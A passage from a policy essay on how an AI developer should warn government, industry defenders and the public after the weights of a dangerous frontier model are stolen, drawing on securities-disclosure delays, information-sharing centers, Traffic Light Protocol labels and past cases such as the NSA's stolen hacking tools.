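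Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require developers to report stolen weights even if no one has yet been hurt. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the office of Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, describes a bill that would give developers seven days to report a theft to the Commerce Department. Moran called it an early-warning mechanism, according to the trade site PYMNTS, but he wanted it to alert policymakers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a 72-hour deadline and limit access to the reports to staff with "a specific need to know". The bill does not require the Secretary of Commerce to act on the reports, as the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* complains.

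### Telling those who can act, or telling everyone

The moderate form of the duty to warn requires telling the people who can act on news of the theft, while the strong form requires telling everyone.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* has the fullest plan for something like the moderate form. A central coordinator, preferably in government, would receive reports of dangerous abilities and pass the important ones to defenders, giving them as much time as possible to respond before the public heard. The plan borrows from the way security researchers handle software flaws, where the finder tells the maker privately and publishes once a fix is ready, when publishing is fairly safe. This approach fits theft imperfectly, because nobody can fix a stolen model and so there is no natural date for telling the public.

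*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a narrower arrangement, in which frontier developers, data centre operators and government would share news of threats through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). The ISAC's main purpose would be to protect AI development, so a hospital might hear of a theft only if a member passed the news on.

The moderate duty makes sense only if somebody can identify the useful defenders in advance and reach them while they still have time to act. It also needs a limit on who is told, because almost anyone who runs a computer network could act on news of the theft, and a message to several thousand hospitals would soon reach the press. As described, the duty could mean telling the twenty largest software makers and the main synthesis firms, or it could mean telling every hospital, and these are very different proposals.

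The strong form has less support. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls public awareness critical to managing misuse, but it is about models whose developers publish the weights. Arnold and Llerena go further, though they would allow governments to inform the public, not require them to. They point to the Hugging Face break-in, after which many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics and employees of rival AI companies who had worked through the published facts. A warning sent only to a list of approved recipients would have missed some of these people.

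That is a good reason to publish at some point, but not necessarily in the first week. An immediate public announcement is justified only if the benefit to defenders whom nobody could have listed outweighs the help it gives attackers. This is most plausible when the thieves have already started spreading the model, because other attackers will then hear about it anyway and any small company could be the next target.

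In the day 0 case, nobody yet knows whether the thieves have passed the model on. A moderate duty would require the developer to warn the big software makers and synthesis firms within a day or two, while the FBI is still asking it to say nothing.

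## The case for telling only the government and letting it decide

On day 0 the FBI asks the developer to stay silent, possibly for good reasons that it can't share. Supporters of confidential reporting think the developer should immediately tell the government everything and let officials decide whom to warn and when. The developer knows what the thief took, but officials may know who the thief is, where the copy has gone and what a warning would ruin.

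### What silence protects

Thieves who hear of a warning may move the stolen weights before the police can seize them. For example, investigators might have traced the copy to a rented server but need ten more days to get warrants and look for other copies.

A rough calculation shows when silence is worth the risk. Let p be the chance that ten more days of silence allow the police to recover every copy before anyone uses one. Let b be the share of the expected harm that defenders could prevent by starting ten days earlier. If a warning would make recovery impossible, silence leaves (1 − p) of the harm and a warning leaves (1 − b), so silence is better only when p is larger than b. If the thief is an employee with the weights on a drive at home, p might be a half, but for a foreign intelligence service it is probably close to zero, so even a small benefit to defenders justifies the warning.

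A warning can also reveal how the theft was discovered. If the theft left no trace in the developer's logs and the FBI heard of it from an informant, thieves who learn of the warning will start looking for the informant. If they succeed, the FBI could lose a source who might have revealed the next theft. Leaving out the details may not help much, because the thieves know what they took and could recognise even a vague description.

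A warning reveals some information about the model. If rival states learned that a developer had an unreleased model that could redesign toxins, they would know the ability was within reach. Secrecy about cyber abilities matters less, since OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold.

Companies might also report less if every report led to a warning. A developer with ambiguous logs can choose how thoroughly to investigate, so officials depend partly on its goodwill. This is only a guess about incentives, though a reasonable one, and the argument would be weaker if the law required companies to report confidentially.

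The best argument for involving the government is that it can improve the warning. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects US government secrets. On 8 December 2026, it said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). An agency that watches those spies might confirm a theft the developer only suspects, or learn that the thieves are interested in power companies rather than hospitals. Officials could then warn the right people with some confidence. This is a strong reason to report to the government on day 0, but it doesn't show that everyone else should wait for the agency to finish.

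### Delays in US stock-market disclosure

US securities law already has a procedure for weighing secrecy against notice. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company with publicly traded shares to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule covers Google and Meta, and would cover OpenAI and Anthropic if they go ahead with their planned share offerings. Losing the weights of a leading model would very probably be material. A listed developer might therefore have to announce a theft to the public, including the thief, even where no state AI law required it to file a confidential report.

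The announcement might not help a hospital much. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. It might satisfy investors' lawyers with a sentence about "unauthorised access to proprietary technology", and a defender who read that sentence would not learn that anyone had stolen a dangerous model.

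The Attorney General can delay the disclosure for up to 30 days if they find that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A second finding allows up to another 30 days. In extraordinary circumstances, a third finding allows a final delay of up to 60 days, but only if the risk is to national security. After 120 days, any further delay needs an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator.

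In its guidelines for these decisions, the Department of Justice (2023) asks whether disclosing an incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is. It expects dangerous disclosures to be less common than dangerous incidents, and notes that prompt disclosure often benefits public safety. Its grounds for delay include protecting a confidential source, preserving a planned operation to seize equipment or arrest someone, and keeping attackers from learning of a technique that has no known fix. It considers the risk higher when the company learned of the incident only from an agency. The FBI could plausibly cite the first two grounds in the day 0 case.

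The department can also delay only part of a disclosure. When an agency wants the delay, the guidelines call for the company's agreement, so the FBI can't use this procedure to silence an unwilling developer. Delaying the public filing also doesn't by itself stop the company from warning selected defenders privately.

Companies have used the procedure, though apparently not often. They had used it "several times" by June 2024, six months after the rule took effect, according to *Cybersecurity* (2024), a note on the legal site TheCorporateCounsel.net that cites the *Wall Street Journal*. *Cyber Incidents* (2024), from the same site, describes a July 2024 filing by AT&T disclosing that the department had approved delays on 9 May and 5 June.

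The theft at F5, a US maker of networking equipment, is a closer parallel to stolen weights. State-backed intruders took source code and details of flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed, which could help them attack F5's customers, according to Sophos' *F5 network compromised*. F5 said in a filing that the Justice Department decided on 12 September 2025 that a delay in disclosure was warranted. The company disclosed the theft 33 days later, on 15 October. CISA ordered government bodies to check their F5 equipment that same day, according to a letter from Senator Cassidy to the company. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) reports that more than 260,000 F5 systems were exposed and that F5's October security update covered 44 newly listed flaws.

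F5's customers could install fixes at about the time they heard of the theft. An earlier announcement might have led other attackers to look for the same flaws before the fixes were ready. But the thieves already had the details, and customers who didn't know about the theft had no special reason to isolate their equipment. Nobody can issue a fix for a stolen model, so waiting a month achieves less unless the police are close to recovering it or the developer spends the month using its own copy to find flaws in common software.

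The SEC rule may not survive in its present form. In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly, freewritings.law reports. Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), requests the same treatment for foreign companies. The request shows that many financial companies dislike public disclosure, but it is weaker evidence that they would conceal thefts to avoid it.

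### Exceptions for the police, and a duty to warn

US laws on stolen personal data also let investigators ask for silence. California's breach-notice law lets a company delay telling the people affected if a law-enforcement agency decides that notice would impede a criminal investigation. The company must notify them promptly once the agency decides that notice would no longer do so. The federal rule for health data is stricter. A written request from an official delays notice for as long as the request specifies, but a spoken request delays it for no more than 30 days. Neither rule covers model weights, which aren't personal data, but the health rule has a simple safeguard that would suit them, because an investigator who wants a longer delay must specify its length in writing.

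Intelligence Community Directive 191, which James Clapper issued in July 2015 as Director of National Intelligence, starts from the opposite assumption. An intelligence agency with "credible and specific information indicating an impending threat" of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or whoever protects them. The directive covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats to institutions and businesses as well as to individuals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015).

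An agency can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger US personnel, sources, methods, or intelligence or defence operations. It can also stay silent if the victim already knows of the threat, is at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, or is reasonably suspected of terrorism, drug trafficking or violent crime. To protect a source, it can deliver the warning anonymously. The federation recounts that in 1995, two decades before the directive, CIA officers in northern Iraq told an American missionary that they were from the State Department when they warned him that Iranian forces planned to kill him.

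The directive probably wouldn't help a hospital on day 0. A theft with no known target isn't a specific threat to anyone, and a criminal who locks a hospital's computers for ransom may not intend to kill. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) and Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) raised the question of cyberattacks soon after Clapper signed the directive. If the NSA later learned that the thieves meant to use the model to shut off a named hospital's ventilators, the duty would be much easier to establish. A DNA synthesis firm would still have trouble qualifying for a warning, because it isn't the intended victim and is only loosely responsible for protecting the victim.

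Congress has since added a record-keeping rule, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*. An agency that warns a US person inside the country under the directive must immediately notify the director of the FBI, which keeps a record. The statute doesn't require a similar record when an agency decides against a warning, though outsiders would most want to check those decisions.

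### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The US government and the leading AI companies had a similar argument in late 2026 about mathematical discoveries. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI, about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The private conversations had begun in the summer, and the matter stayed secret for months.

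On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. In its notice, it called the encryption flaws discovered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "a significant threat". In a joint statement that day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Putting officials in charge of a warning evidently doesn't guarantee that defenders get one clear message.

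Unnamed sources then told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The sources said the agency was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had paused. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing advances in technology.

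In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no affected algorithm, restricted access to the findings and declined to publish their methods or exact timelines. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on a podcast and said the government was right to decide who sees such work.

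The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser distinguishes careful disclosure from slower research. She argues that people need time to assess a discovery and protect systems before its details come out, but that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Her article acknowledges that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and other specialists made similar arguments. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

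This episode is fairly good evidence for confidential reporting. The companies went to the government, and the government told the public what to do without revealing the weaknesses. VandeHei writes that the NSA issued its warning sooner than the companies expected. Reuters reports that Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. But outsiders can't tell whether the months of silence were necessary, because the companies are keeping the timeline secret.

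Silence protects more in this case than it would after a theft. As far as the public knows, no attacker has the discoveries, so keeping them secret may delay attacks until someone else finds the same weaknesses, but a thief already has the stolen weights. Cryptographers had also prepared a replacement for the weak systems, so officials could give one clear instruction, while defenders against a stolen model have a long list of partial measures. If the government could warn the public about secret mathematics within months, it would need a strong reason to stay silent for as long about a stolen model.

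VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the code-breaking work. Someone who stole the unreleased models might be able to use them to find the same weaknesses, and the companies' restrictions on who may read the findings would then protect very little.

### When officials have reasons to stay silent

A developer that tells only the government relies on officials to decide whether to warn defenders, but the AI laws don't require officials to make that decision. An agency may lack the staff to assess the report, or assume that another agency is dealing with it. Investigators who hope to make an arrest may also want to put off a warning repeatedly, a week at a time.

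Some agencies benefit from keeping quiet. The NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else has noticed. It had kept software flaws secret for its own use before someone stole its hacking tools. After a weight theft, an intelligence agency might prefer to watch the thieves use the model and learn what they are after, even if some of their targets are hospitals. VandeHei compares the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of how officials handled the encryption problem, but the public has little way to check whether they handle the next one equally well.

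Supporters of confidential reporting can reply that the developer has bad reasons for silence too. News of a theft could lower its share price, bring lawsuits or embarrass it before a stock-market launch. If officials don't decide, the company will, and it probably knows less about the thief. This is a good argument against leaving the decision to the company alone, but it doesn't justify giving officials unlimited discretion.

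Defenders in other countries have a separate complaint, which is that US officials might tell only close allies. These defenders are at risk too, because a stolen model can find flaws in software that hospitals use in Munich as well as in Chicago, and a pathogen can start spreading anywhere. Directive 191 at least shows that American agencies can accept a duty towards foreigners. If the developer has signed the EU Code, its report to the AI Office would also let European officials act without waiting for the US government.

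### A time limit on silence

A deadline would give investigators a head start and stop officials from waiting indefinitely, but Item 1.05's limit, which was designed for investors, is far too long for hospitals. Suppose a listed company's disclosure falls due on day 10. Item 1.05's delays could postpone it to day 40, then day 70, then day 130. If the thieves attack on day 45 and a useful defence takes 30 days, the warning has to arrive by day 15. A limit of about two weeks would be more sensible, or less if investigators had signs that the thieves were already running the model.

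A short limit would sometimes spoil a good investigation, so officials need a way to extend it. They should have to show a realistic prospect of recovering every copy, or a specific operation that a warning would wreck, and somebody outside the investigation should decide. Item 1.05 is weak on this point because the Department of Justice, which contains the FBI and may want the silence, has sole discretion over the delay. Officials might also treat any limit as an allowance to use up. AT&T got its second delay 27 days after the first, and F5 waited more than a month after its approval.

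Informants need protection on day 15 as much as on day 1, so a deadline alone can't protect them, and officials would have to change what they say. They could tell software makers about particular flaws, or urge hospitals to install certain fixes quickly, without mentioning a theft. If that would still expose an informant, they would have a reason for extending the deadline, but they should have to explain why no safer wording would do.

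The limit would also have to cover foreign defenders, or it would only set a date for telling Americans before everyone else. In the day 0 case, the FBI would have until about day 14 to recover the copy or justify more silence. If it did neither, the developer could warn software makers and synthesis firms, including those abroad, without the FBI's permission.

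## The case for warning a limited circle of defenders

Supporters of a limited warning would have the developer immediately tell the few dozen people who can do the most about a stolen model, on condition that they keep the news to themselves, and tell more people as the need for secrecy fades. Security teams already handle dangerous news in roughly this way, so the rules and many of the mailing lists exist. This middle position gives the developer an alternative to the two options that the FBI's request on day 0 seems to leave: telling no other outsider, or telling thousands of security teams and, eventually, the thief.

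### How an alert reaches an industry

Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) keep the best-established lists. A US presidential directive called for these centers in 1998, and banks set up the first a year later. When a company applies, the ISAC checks that it works in the sector, and the company agrees to keep the information it receives confidential. Many ISACs charge a fee that rises with the member's revenue.

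A member that finds something worrying sends it to the ISAC's analysts, who can remove the member's name, add information from other sources and label the alert to show how widely it may be shared. Other members get the alert by email, on a private website or as a data feed that their security software reads. ISACs also share warnings with one another through a national council.

Sharing bodies serve their members first, though. In May 2000 a financial sharing body learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the US government did, but didn't directly alert the agencies concerned, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. The virus spread to an estimated 10 per cent of all internet-connected devices. CNAS blames the legal risks of sharing, but a membership body may simply not think of outsiders.

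### What the labels permit

Most such alerts carry a Traffic Light Protocol label. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, revised the protocol in 2022. Its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* describes the labels as "sharing boundaries" for recipients.

| Label | Who may see the message | Possible use after a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Telling named engineers at a browser maker what the model does best |
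| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Giving a cloud provider's security staff technical clues to the model |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | Advising a security contractor and the hospitals it protects |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Advising security staff across a whole sector |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advising the public |

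The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium explains that if the sender of GREEN information doesn't define the "community" it can be shared with, recipients should assume that it means everyone in cyber defence.

The labels depend on trust, because CISA says TLP "is not legally binding". Someone who leaks a RED message may never get another, but ignoring the label does not itself break the law. A developer could add a confidentiality contract, ideally signed by recipients before any theft, because negotiating one afterwards could easily take up the first week.

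### Clearances and tearlines

Government secrets are harder to share, because a company employee normally needs a security clearance to attend a classified briefing, and getting one can take months. Agencies can grant access faster when they want to. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and briefed them by video at more than 40 field offices on who was attacking their websites.

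After the briefing, a hospital's security chief can't tell uncleared colleagues why she wants to cut off remote access. Intelligence agencies get round this problem with a "tearline". An analyst writes the full report, then restates the useful findings below a line, leaving out the source and the method of collection. Once the agency has checked that the lower part doesn't reveal either, recipients can detach it and pass it on under looser rules. For example, the lower part might include the thieves' interest in hospitals, but it would leave out that an informant in the group had reported it.

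What a developer finds in its own logs wouldn't normally be classified, so the developer can describe it without a tearline (a version of a classified report cleared for wider sharing). It could warn a small circle of defenders on day 1, and officials could add their intelligence later. A developer that knows about the theft only because the FBI told it has much less freedom to warn others.

### One theft, three messages

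By day 2 of the running example, the developer might have three versions of its warning ready. The first is TLP:RED, for a call with named engineers at the main browser makers:

> Someone probably copied the weights of our unreleased model about six days ago. We can see a large transfer but haven't confirmed what was in it. In our tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in browsers and built working attacks on them without human help. We are running our own copy against your current release and will send you what it finds, starting tonight. The FBI is investigating. Please don't discuss this with anyone who isn't on the call.

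The second is TLP:AMBER, for ISACs to send to hospitals, banks, utilities and DNA synthesis firms:

> An unauthorised party probably has a copy of an AI model with strong cyber and biology abilities. Expect faster attacks on newly published flaws. For the next 30 days, install fixes on internet-facing systems within 24 hours and turn off any remote access you don't need. Synthesis firms should check first orders from new customers by hand. You may share this with clients who need it to protect themselves.

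The third is TLP:CLEAR, for a public website:

> Attackers can use AI to exploit known flaws soon after publication. Turn on automatic updates, and update your browser, phone and router today.

Only the people on the RED call learn whose model was stolen and how good it is at attacking their product. The engineers on the call can't repeat any of this to the colleagues who will write the fixes, so the developer would have to send details of the flaws separately, marked AMBER+STRICT. Synthesis firms would need a separate RED call about the model's biological abilities, because browser engineers have no reason to hear about those.

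Readers of the AMBER message learn of the theft but not the company's name, although they could guess it from a short list. The CLEAR message is true, but it doesn't reveal that anything has happened, so most readers will treat it like any other reminder to install updates.

### The channels open in late 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The trade site Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described the plan as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. By early December there was no public sign that the center had opened.

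Some people who run existing channels doubt that the government needs a new one. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use and that trusted processes for sharing sensitive intelligence already exist. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that building on existing relationships would be faster. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, through which six large AI companies share threat information. Both have an interest in the answer, but they are right about speed. The developer could telephone the health and finance ISACs on the afternoon of day 0. Their argument is weaker for biology, because a stolen model's ability to redesign toxins falls outside the purpose of an information-technology ISAC.

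President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 produced results sooner. It told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, and the White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of software flaws found by AI, ranks them, and passes some to an established system at Carnegie Mellon University that works with software makers to fix them, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's note. Participation is voluntary.

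After a theft, the developer could use its own copy of the model to find software flaws and send them to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which could prioritise them over less urgent ones. But the clearinghouse handles software flaws, not news of thefts. The White House (2026) also promised "actionable threat and remediation information" for defenders in government and the private sector, which might include a warning about a theft. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to fix first. At the end of July the government still hadn't explained how companies could join or how it would keep their submissions confidential.

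CISA's AI collaboration playbook, from January 2025, is a closer fit in principle. It explains how the agency's industry and foreign partners can voluntarily share information about incidents involving AI systems, and what CISA will do with that information. But CISA may struggle to follow it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, says CISA now sends fewer alerts and blames cuts to its staff and funding, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). When President Trump announced a task force in October 2026 to coordinate with AI firms and infrastructure operators, CISA was "nowhere to be seen", according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

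Others have proposed more channels. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an industry alliance announced plans in August for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, and *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an "AI threat fusion center". A developer with an hour to spare on day 0 would probably do better with a list of telephone numbers than with either of these.

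### A sharing law that keeps expiring

A company's lawyers may worry first that warning a limited circle of defenders will get the company sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addresses this worry. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or with one another, including from antitrust claims. It also exempts what they give the government from public-records requests, but it doesn't require anyone to share.

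The act would probably cover part of the sample warnings, because it uses the same broad definition of an indicator as CIRCIA. Daniel told Roll Call that the present definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", though he wants Congress to update them. A warning to synthesis firms about redesigned toxins would be harder to bring under the act, because the act protects sharing for a cybersecurity purpose and the firms would be looking for a biological threat. The protections have conditions even for cyber threats, so a developer would need advice before relying on them.

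The act also keeps expiring. It first lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. The latest extension became law in September 2026 and runs to 11 December (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). In November, 35 industry groups urged Congress to pass a longer renewal (DiMolfetta, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't allow a longer renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

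It isn't clear how much sharing depends on the act. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's guess that its expiry would cut the flow of threat information by 80 to 90 per cent. Daniel, who co-wrote that commentary, said in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have put off companies that were new to sharing. The protections were in force for most of the year, so this is an imperfect test. It suggests that companies with an established habit of sharing continue for a while, but a frontier developer that has never warned a hospital has no such habit.

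### Synthesis firms, hospitals and other countries

Hospitals have the best channel of the three. Health-ISAC sends alerts to its members around the world, and the American Hospital Association passes warnings to many US hospitals that aren't Health-ISAC members. A small rural hospital may still have nobody on duty to read these messages.

The channels for warning DNA synthesis firms are more scattered. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium includes many of the large firms, which follow a common screening protocol. BIO-ISAC, founded in 2021, shares information mainly about digital threats to biotechnology companies. Neither covers every firm that sells DNA. But a few firms and researchers have kept a weakness in screening software confidential while they repaired it, so a RED call to the largest firms seems practical. Small firms would be harder to reach, and a customer who wanted to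 avoid scrutiny would presumably go to them.

Defenders abroad depend on their national cyber agencies, which exchange alerts through FIRST and, in Europe, through an official network of response teams. The TLP labels help because these agencies already use them, whereas most foreign staff can't attend US classified briefings. A hospital in Munich would hear of the theft if somebody told the German cyber agency, and the developer is free to do that itself.

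### How far the circle can widen

Each additional organisation told about the theft makes it more likely that the news will reach the thief. If each has a 1 per cent chance of letting this happen within ten days, independently of the others, the chance of a leak from a circle of n organisations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18 per cent for 20 organisations and 87 per cent for 200.

The earlier comparison between silence and a warning can now include L, the chance of a leak. As before, p is the chance that the police recover every copy if the thief hears nothing, and b is the share of the remaining harm that an early warning prevents. If a leak ruins the recovery, a limited-circle warning leaves (1 − b) × (1 − p(1 − L)) of the expected harm. Suppose warning the 20 most useful organisations prevents a fifth of the harm, and warning 200 prevents two-fifths.

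| Harm that remains | Silence | Warn 20 | Warn 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with a drive at home (p = 0.5) | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| Foreign intelligence service (p = 0.1) | 90% | 73% | 59% |

These inputs are invented, and in the first row silence would be the better choice if the circle were slightly more likely to leak. Under most reasonable numbers, though, warning a small circle does little harm when the police have a good chance of success, and the developer should warn many more people when they don't. An immediate warning to every hospital would leak within days at any plausible rate, so the AMBER message should contain nothing that would help the thief. The only helpful thing the thief could learn from the sample message is that somebody has noticed the theft.

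Limited circles have sometimes kept secrets and sometimes leaked them. In June 2017, researchers told Intel about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, and engineers at several large companies worked on repairs for about seven months. Reporters worked out the story from changes to the Linux operating system only a few days before the planned announcement. In 2012, however, Microsoft expelled a Chinese company from a programme that gives security firms early details of flaws, because the company had broken its confidentiality agreement and attack code had leaked. A stolen frontier model would interest reporters far more than a processor flaw, and recipients would know something that could move a listed company's share price, so the 1 per cent figure may be optimistic.

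### Those left outside

Smaller cloud companies weren't told about Meltdown and Spectre in advance, so they had to start work when the news broke. A limited circle warned after a weight theft would leave out many of the most likely victims. Meserole expects AI to make it worthwhile to attack small water, energy, health and local-government operators that skilled hackers would once have ignored. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and the ISAC that serves them has lost federal support.

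A small town can benefit from the warning without knowing about the theft. If its browser maker fixes a flaw and its security contractor watches the logs more closely, the town is safer. This doesn't help with old equipment that no longer gets updates, or with an operator that has no contractor.

It also leaves a question of fairness, which the US government faced after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. On 5 December 1988 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that someone would bomb a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. Aviation officials passed the threat to airlines, the State Department sent it to embassies, and the embassy in Moscow posted it on a staff notice board, but nobody told the travelling public. On 21 December a bomb destroyed flight 103, which had started in Frankfurt, over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

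Investigators concluded that the call was a hoax and the timing a coincidence. The victims' families were still angry that embassy staff had been given a chance to change their flights when other passengers had not. In 1990 Congress barred officials from warning selected travellers of a threat to aviation unless the threat applied only to them. The State Department adopted a "no double standard" policy, under which it must warn private citizens whenever it warns its own staff of a danger that applies to both.

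Neither rule stopped officials from briefing airlines in confidence. An airline that is warned can search bags more carefully, which protects every passenger, while a diplomat who changes flights protects only himself. The same reasoning would justify telling a browser maker about a stolen model before telling a hospital, since the browser maker's fix would protect the hospital too. It wouldn't justify telling only the hospitals that pay ISAC fees.

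Confidential briefings can fail too. A month before the Lockerbie bombing, US officials warned airlines about bombs hidden in Toshiba radio-cassette players, and the bomb on Pan Am flight 103 was hidden in one.

In the day 0 case, the developer could speak to the main software makers, cloud providers and synthesis firms on day 1 or 2, preferably after the FBI had checked the contact list for anyone close to a suspect. Hospitals would get the AMBER message later, within the two-week limit on silence. They should all get it on the same day, whether or not they belong to an ISAC.

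## What happened when stolen hacking tools were disclosed

No developer is known to have warned defenders about a stolen frontier model, but two organisations have had to decide whom to tell after their hacking tools were stolen. The NSA eventually told one company privately, but criminals and spies still used some of the NSA's stolen code to do billions of dollars of damage. The security company FireEye publicly announced the theft of its tools and published ways to detect them on the same day.

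### Three years of watching for thieves

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in version 1 of Server Message Block (SMB), which Windows computers use to share files over a network. The flaw let an attacker run code on someone else's machine remotely. The agency kept the flaw secret for five years, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). If it had told Microsoft, a fix would have made the tool useless on updated machines.

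In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder. The first tools were designed to attack equipment from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet. A month later, Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative’s ‘Mistake’* (2016) reported investigators' leading theory that an NSA operative had left these tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and Russian hackers had found them. The operative admitted the mistake soon after making it, but the agency didn't tell the manufacturers. It adjusted its sensors to detect other people using the tools. It saw no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, so it did not feel obliged to give an immediate warning.

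Watching might have shown the NSA whom its rivals were attacking, and it let the agency keep using the tools. But an agency can easily miss a careful thief. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a separate group of spies who used variants of other NSA-linked tools against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium in March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec, a security company, published this about three years after the attacks. It doesn't know how the group got the tools, but thinks the group may have rebuilt them from network traffic captured during an NSA attack.

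Lawfare's *The NSA's Hubris and the Shadow Brokers 0-day* argues that the NSA should tell a product's maker about a dangerous flaw once it has reason to suspect that an adversary knows about it, even if no one has used it. This rule is better than the NSA's test, which, like California's SB 53, applies too late.

### From a private tip to a public dump

The Shadow Brokers listed their Windows tools in January 2017. On 16 January, the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT (now part of CISA), responded to press reports of a possible SMB flaw. Its advice, recorded in CISA's *SMB Security Best Practices* (2017), was to consider turning off SMB version 1 and blocking all SMB traffic at the network edge. TechTarget's *US CERT reminds users that Windows SMB v1 needs to die* notes that nobody had publicly confirmed the flaw existed at that point.

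The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, though the date isn't public. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* cites a Washington Post report that the agency did so after learning of the theft, because it feared a large attack. Microsoft postponed its February updates at the last minute with little explanation, and released the fix on 14 March. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) notes that Microsoft credited nobody with finding the flaw, and that it sometimes withholds credit at the finder's request.

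Two days later, US-CERT published a short notice that encouraged everyone to install the update but didn't mention a theft. A Homeland Security official later described an "aggressive awareness campaign" to get companies to install the fix, and told Reuters, "This one, we knew it could be a problem" (*The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus*, 2017).

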